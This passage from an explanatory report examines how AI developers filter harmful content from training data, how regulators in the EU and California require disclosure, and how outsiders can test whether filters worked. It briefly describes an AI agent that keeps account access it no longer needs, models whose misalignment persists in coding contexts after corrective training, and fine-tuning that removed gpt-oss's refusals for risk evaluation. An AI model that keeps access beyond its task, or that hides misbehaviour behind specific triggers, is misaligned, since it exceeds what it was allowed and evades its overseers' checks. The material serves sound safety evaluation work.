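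The ordinary model scored 44.7%, which is close to the 50% that guessing would give and so shows little tendency either way. This model was also the most inclined to choose an option by its position. Because the researchers averaged over both orders, that habit would pull its score towards 50%. Some of the apparent benefit of filtering may therefore come from the filtered model answering the questions more consistently.

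It is also unclear how much the method would add to a stronger training process. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action only 7.7% of the time in the same test. The safety examples in the study's post-training mostly covered misuse and toxic language, not the kinds of choice the test measured, and the researchers left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind. Adding good examples lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

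*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) supports the general approach with evidence that documents written like pretraining text are especially effective for teaching values. However, a lack of computing power prevented a clean comparison with instruction tuning.

### Tendencies that no single answer reveals

An output filter would block few of the answers in these tests, because choosing an option breaks no rule about weapons, hate or self-harm. A filter could also miss problems in ordinary use. For example, a model that manages a company's computer accounts might be slightly too willing to keep access it no longer needs. It gives a plausible reason each time, and sometimes the reason is correct. The problem is how often the model keeps such access, which is almost impossible to judge from a single answer.

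Many answers can reveal it. If a model normally chooses one of two options about half the time, the number of answers needed before a shift of size d stands out from chance is roughly

n = 1 / d²

If the bias towards Boeing in Graf's largest pretrained model appeared in its answers at the measured rate, a developer would need about 28 answers to detect the shift of 19 points, and about 1,400 to detect the 2.7 points left after instruction tuning. With that many answers, each shift would be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. The developer would also have to know which question to ask and how a clean model would answer it.

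Checking thousands of a model's answers can miss misbehaviour if none of them come from the setting that triggers it. In experiments described in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models first on insecure code, which made them misbehave more widely, and then on examples of helpful and harmless answers. The more of these examples the models were trained on, the less they misbehaved on standard tests. But when the instructions set up a coding task, the misbehaviour persisted even after the longest corrective training.

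Filtering training data one document at a time can fail in a similar way. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples that were acceptable in their original context can lead a model to give unsafe, discriminatory or privacy-violating answers in other contexts. Checking each example separately would have given no grounds for removing any of them.

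## Checking what a developer has filtered

A developer that claims to have "filtered harmful content" may have dropped a list of pornographic websites or removed most of virology. The claim does not show whether the filter worked, either. Someone who has to judge it, such as a regulator or a company choosing a model, can ask these questions in order:

1. Which categories of text did the developer remove?
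2. At which stage did it remove them?
3. What method did it use?
4. How much text did it remove?
5. How often was the filter wrong?
6. Did the developer train a comparison model without the filter?

"Harmful" can mean sexual content, personal data, hate speech or weapons knowledge, and a filter for one of these does little about the others. A company may also use "filtering" to mean an output filter, which keeps nothing out of the training data. Even a filter on training data may cover only web pages and miss scientific papers that the developer added later.

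At least 30 of the 47 models that Baack reviewed used Common Crawl, usually in a version that another organisation had filtered. If a developer names a public version, anyone can download and search it. But developers of some of the other models disclosed too little for Baack to tell whether they had used Common Crawl. Baack gives GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 as examples of popular models with undisclosed training data.

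The amount removed and the error rates are most useful together, because they allow a reader to estimate what is still in the data:

harmful documents left = documents removed × precision × (1 − recall) / recall

Suppose a filter removed 10 million documents with a precision of 45% and a recall of 90%. Then 4.5 million of the removed documents were harmful, and the filter missed about 500,000 others. A reader can work this out only if the developer reports all three figures. The developer should also describe the documents it tested the filter on, since error rates from artificial examples may not hold for real web pages.

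A model might still learn a subject from documents the filter missed, so the only way to see the filter's effect on the model is to compare it with one trained on unfiltered text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien's team published such a comparison model, along with the share of documents removed and the compute used for filtering. Training a leading commercial model a second time without the filter would cost far too much, but its developer could train two small models, one with the filter and one without.

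### Beam and gpt-oss

The company Reflection released its open-weight model Beam in November 2026, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. The table applies the six questions to what the two companies published.

| Question | Beam | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Duplicates, sexual content, personal data | Harmful content, especially dangerous biology |
| Stage | Pretraining | Pretraining |
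| Method | Automated filtering, no details | Filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o |
| Amount removed | Not given | Not given |
| Errors | Not given | Not given |
| Comparison model | None | A different model, o4-mini |

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, removing near-duplicates and filtering for quality cut the developers' web text, excluding the non-English part, from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. The developers also tested a filter for scanned pages on which the text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself. The filter had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. They give no such figures for their filter for sexual content. Since they leave the detection of individual harms to future training, a company considering Beam should assume that the model learned from whatever weapons text got through the quality filters.

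Reflection rates Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "limited", by which it means that Beam does not materially add to the threat from similar open-weight models that people can already download. The rating does not measure the model's knowledge of such weapons.

OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that it reused GPT-4o's filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a category more closely tied to the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

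To see whether halving the biology text in gpt-oss's training data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests whose biology data the company had not cut in the same way. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology, but the two models did about equally well. This is weak evidence about the filters, because the models differ in other ways and o4-mini's training data may have gone through the same weapons filters. Halving the biology text is also a mild step, since a model can often learn a fact from the half that remains.

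Outsiders drew similar conclusions from the published scores. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt had hoped that filtering would greatly lower the model's virology scores but saw no sign of this. Greenblatt guessed that the filtering did very little but put the chance of a big effect at about 40%. One commenter welcomed the filtering but pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how much text it removed or how sophisticated its filters were, and thought a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets. That seems right for most of the six questions. A company could publish the share of text it removed without helping anyone evade its filters, though publishing a blocklist might help people word text to get past it.

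### Google and Anthropic

Google published even less about the training data for Gemini 3, which it launched in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the accounts of training data in Google's model card and in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as very brief.

Anthropic is harder to judge because it has published detailed research on filtering. Chen and colleagues answer several of the six questions, but only for models they trained for their experiment, not for any version of Claude that customers use. According to Wei, Anthropic decided against relying on such filtering, so it would be a mistake to cite the experiment as proof that Claude lacks weapons knowledge.

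### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the standard form they must use. The duty covers open-weight models too. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the EU market when the duty began.

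The EU's AI Office began enforcing the training-data rule on schedule on 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027.

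In one field of the form, developers must describe in general terms how they avoided or removed content that breaks EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. They do not have to reveal trade secrets. A recipe for a nerve agent might count as terrorist content, but virology papers and crude insults are usually legal, so developers need not mention any filters for them.

Developers also do not have to report the amount removed, the error rates or a comparison model on the form. They give the size of the text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. This is the size after processing, so a reader cannot work out how much the developer removed.

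### How developers have filled in the form

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade these summaries using 242 checks. In January 2026 they found only four documents that developers had presented as summaries, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

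By early December, the online tracker AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which uses the same method, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none, including gpt-oss. These are some of the grades, which run from A+ to F:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
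| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

A good grade is not evidence of good filtering, because the researchers average the scores for eight sections and the removal of illegal content is only part of one. If all eight sections applied, a summary with full marks on seven and zero on that one would score 87.5%, enough for a B+.

The wording of the individual answers is more useful than the grade. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them. The researchers found no removal measures in the relevant section of xAI's summary for Grok. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which crawls, so an outsider could not even examine the pages they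 had started from.

### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the training data for any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information. These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

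The law, as California passed it in 2024, also requires a developer to say whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. A developer could mention a harm filter there, but the law does not specifically require it to disclose harm filters, how much they removed or how often they were wrong.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions in their first disclosures and withheld details of particular datasets.

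xAI sued to overturn the law, partly on the ground that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed. In CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, an advocacy group that supports the law said it expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026.

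### What outsiders can test without the data

It is easier to show that a filter failed than that it worked. A tester can run the usual memorisation test on a page that the filter should have removed. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, the page or a copy of it probably got into the training data. If it doesn't, the tester has learned little, because models do not memorise most of the pages they train on.

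Testers can also ask harmless questions about the subject the developer says it removed. If a model answers detailed virology questions correctly with web search switched off, it learned some virology in training. Wrong answers may only mean that the model is weak in general, so testers should compare its virology score with its scores in neighbouring subjects. If it does well in general biology but no better than chance in virology, it probably wasn't trained on the virology text, or its developer suppressed the knowledge afterwards.

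With an open-weight model, retraining on a little text about the subject can help distinguish these two explanations. Fast recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge, while slow recovery fits a filter better. The tester needs a similar unfiltered model to judge what counts as slow.

### Why a refusal is not evidence of removal

A refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and it outscored human experts on the same test. They attribute the improvement partly to the end of the refusals and partly to the new training, so the second score overstates what the released model already knew.

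Many tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. In that case,

score = (1 − share of questions refused) × accuracy on the questions answered

Beam's developers scored refusals as wrong answers on three of their four biology knowledge tests and did not count them separately, so a low score on one of those tests could come from either ignorance or caution. For example, a model that refuses half the questions and gets 80% of the others right scores 40%, the same as a model that answers everything and gets 40% right. On the fourth test, they also report the refusal rate and the accuracy on the remaining questions.

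Even that second figure can be misleading, because a model may refuse the questions closest to weapons and answer the ordinary ones, which would leave its most dangerous knowledge untested.

The better approach is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. Outsiders can do this only with an open-weight model, and for other models they need the developer to provide such a version. OpenAI had a version of o3 that did not refuse, which Wallace and colleagues compared with gpt-oss.
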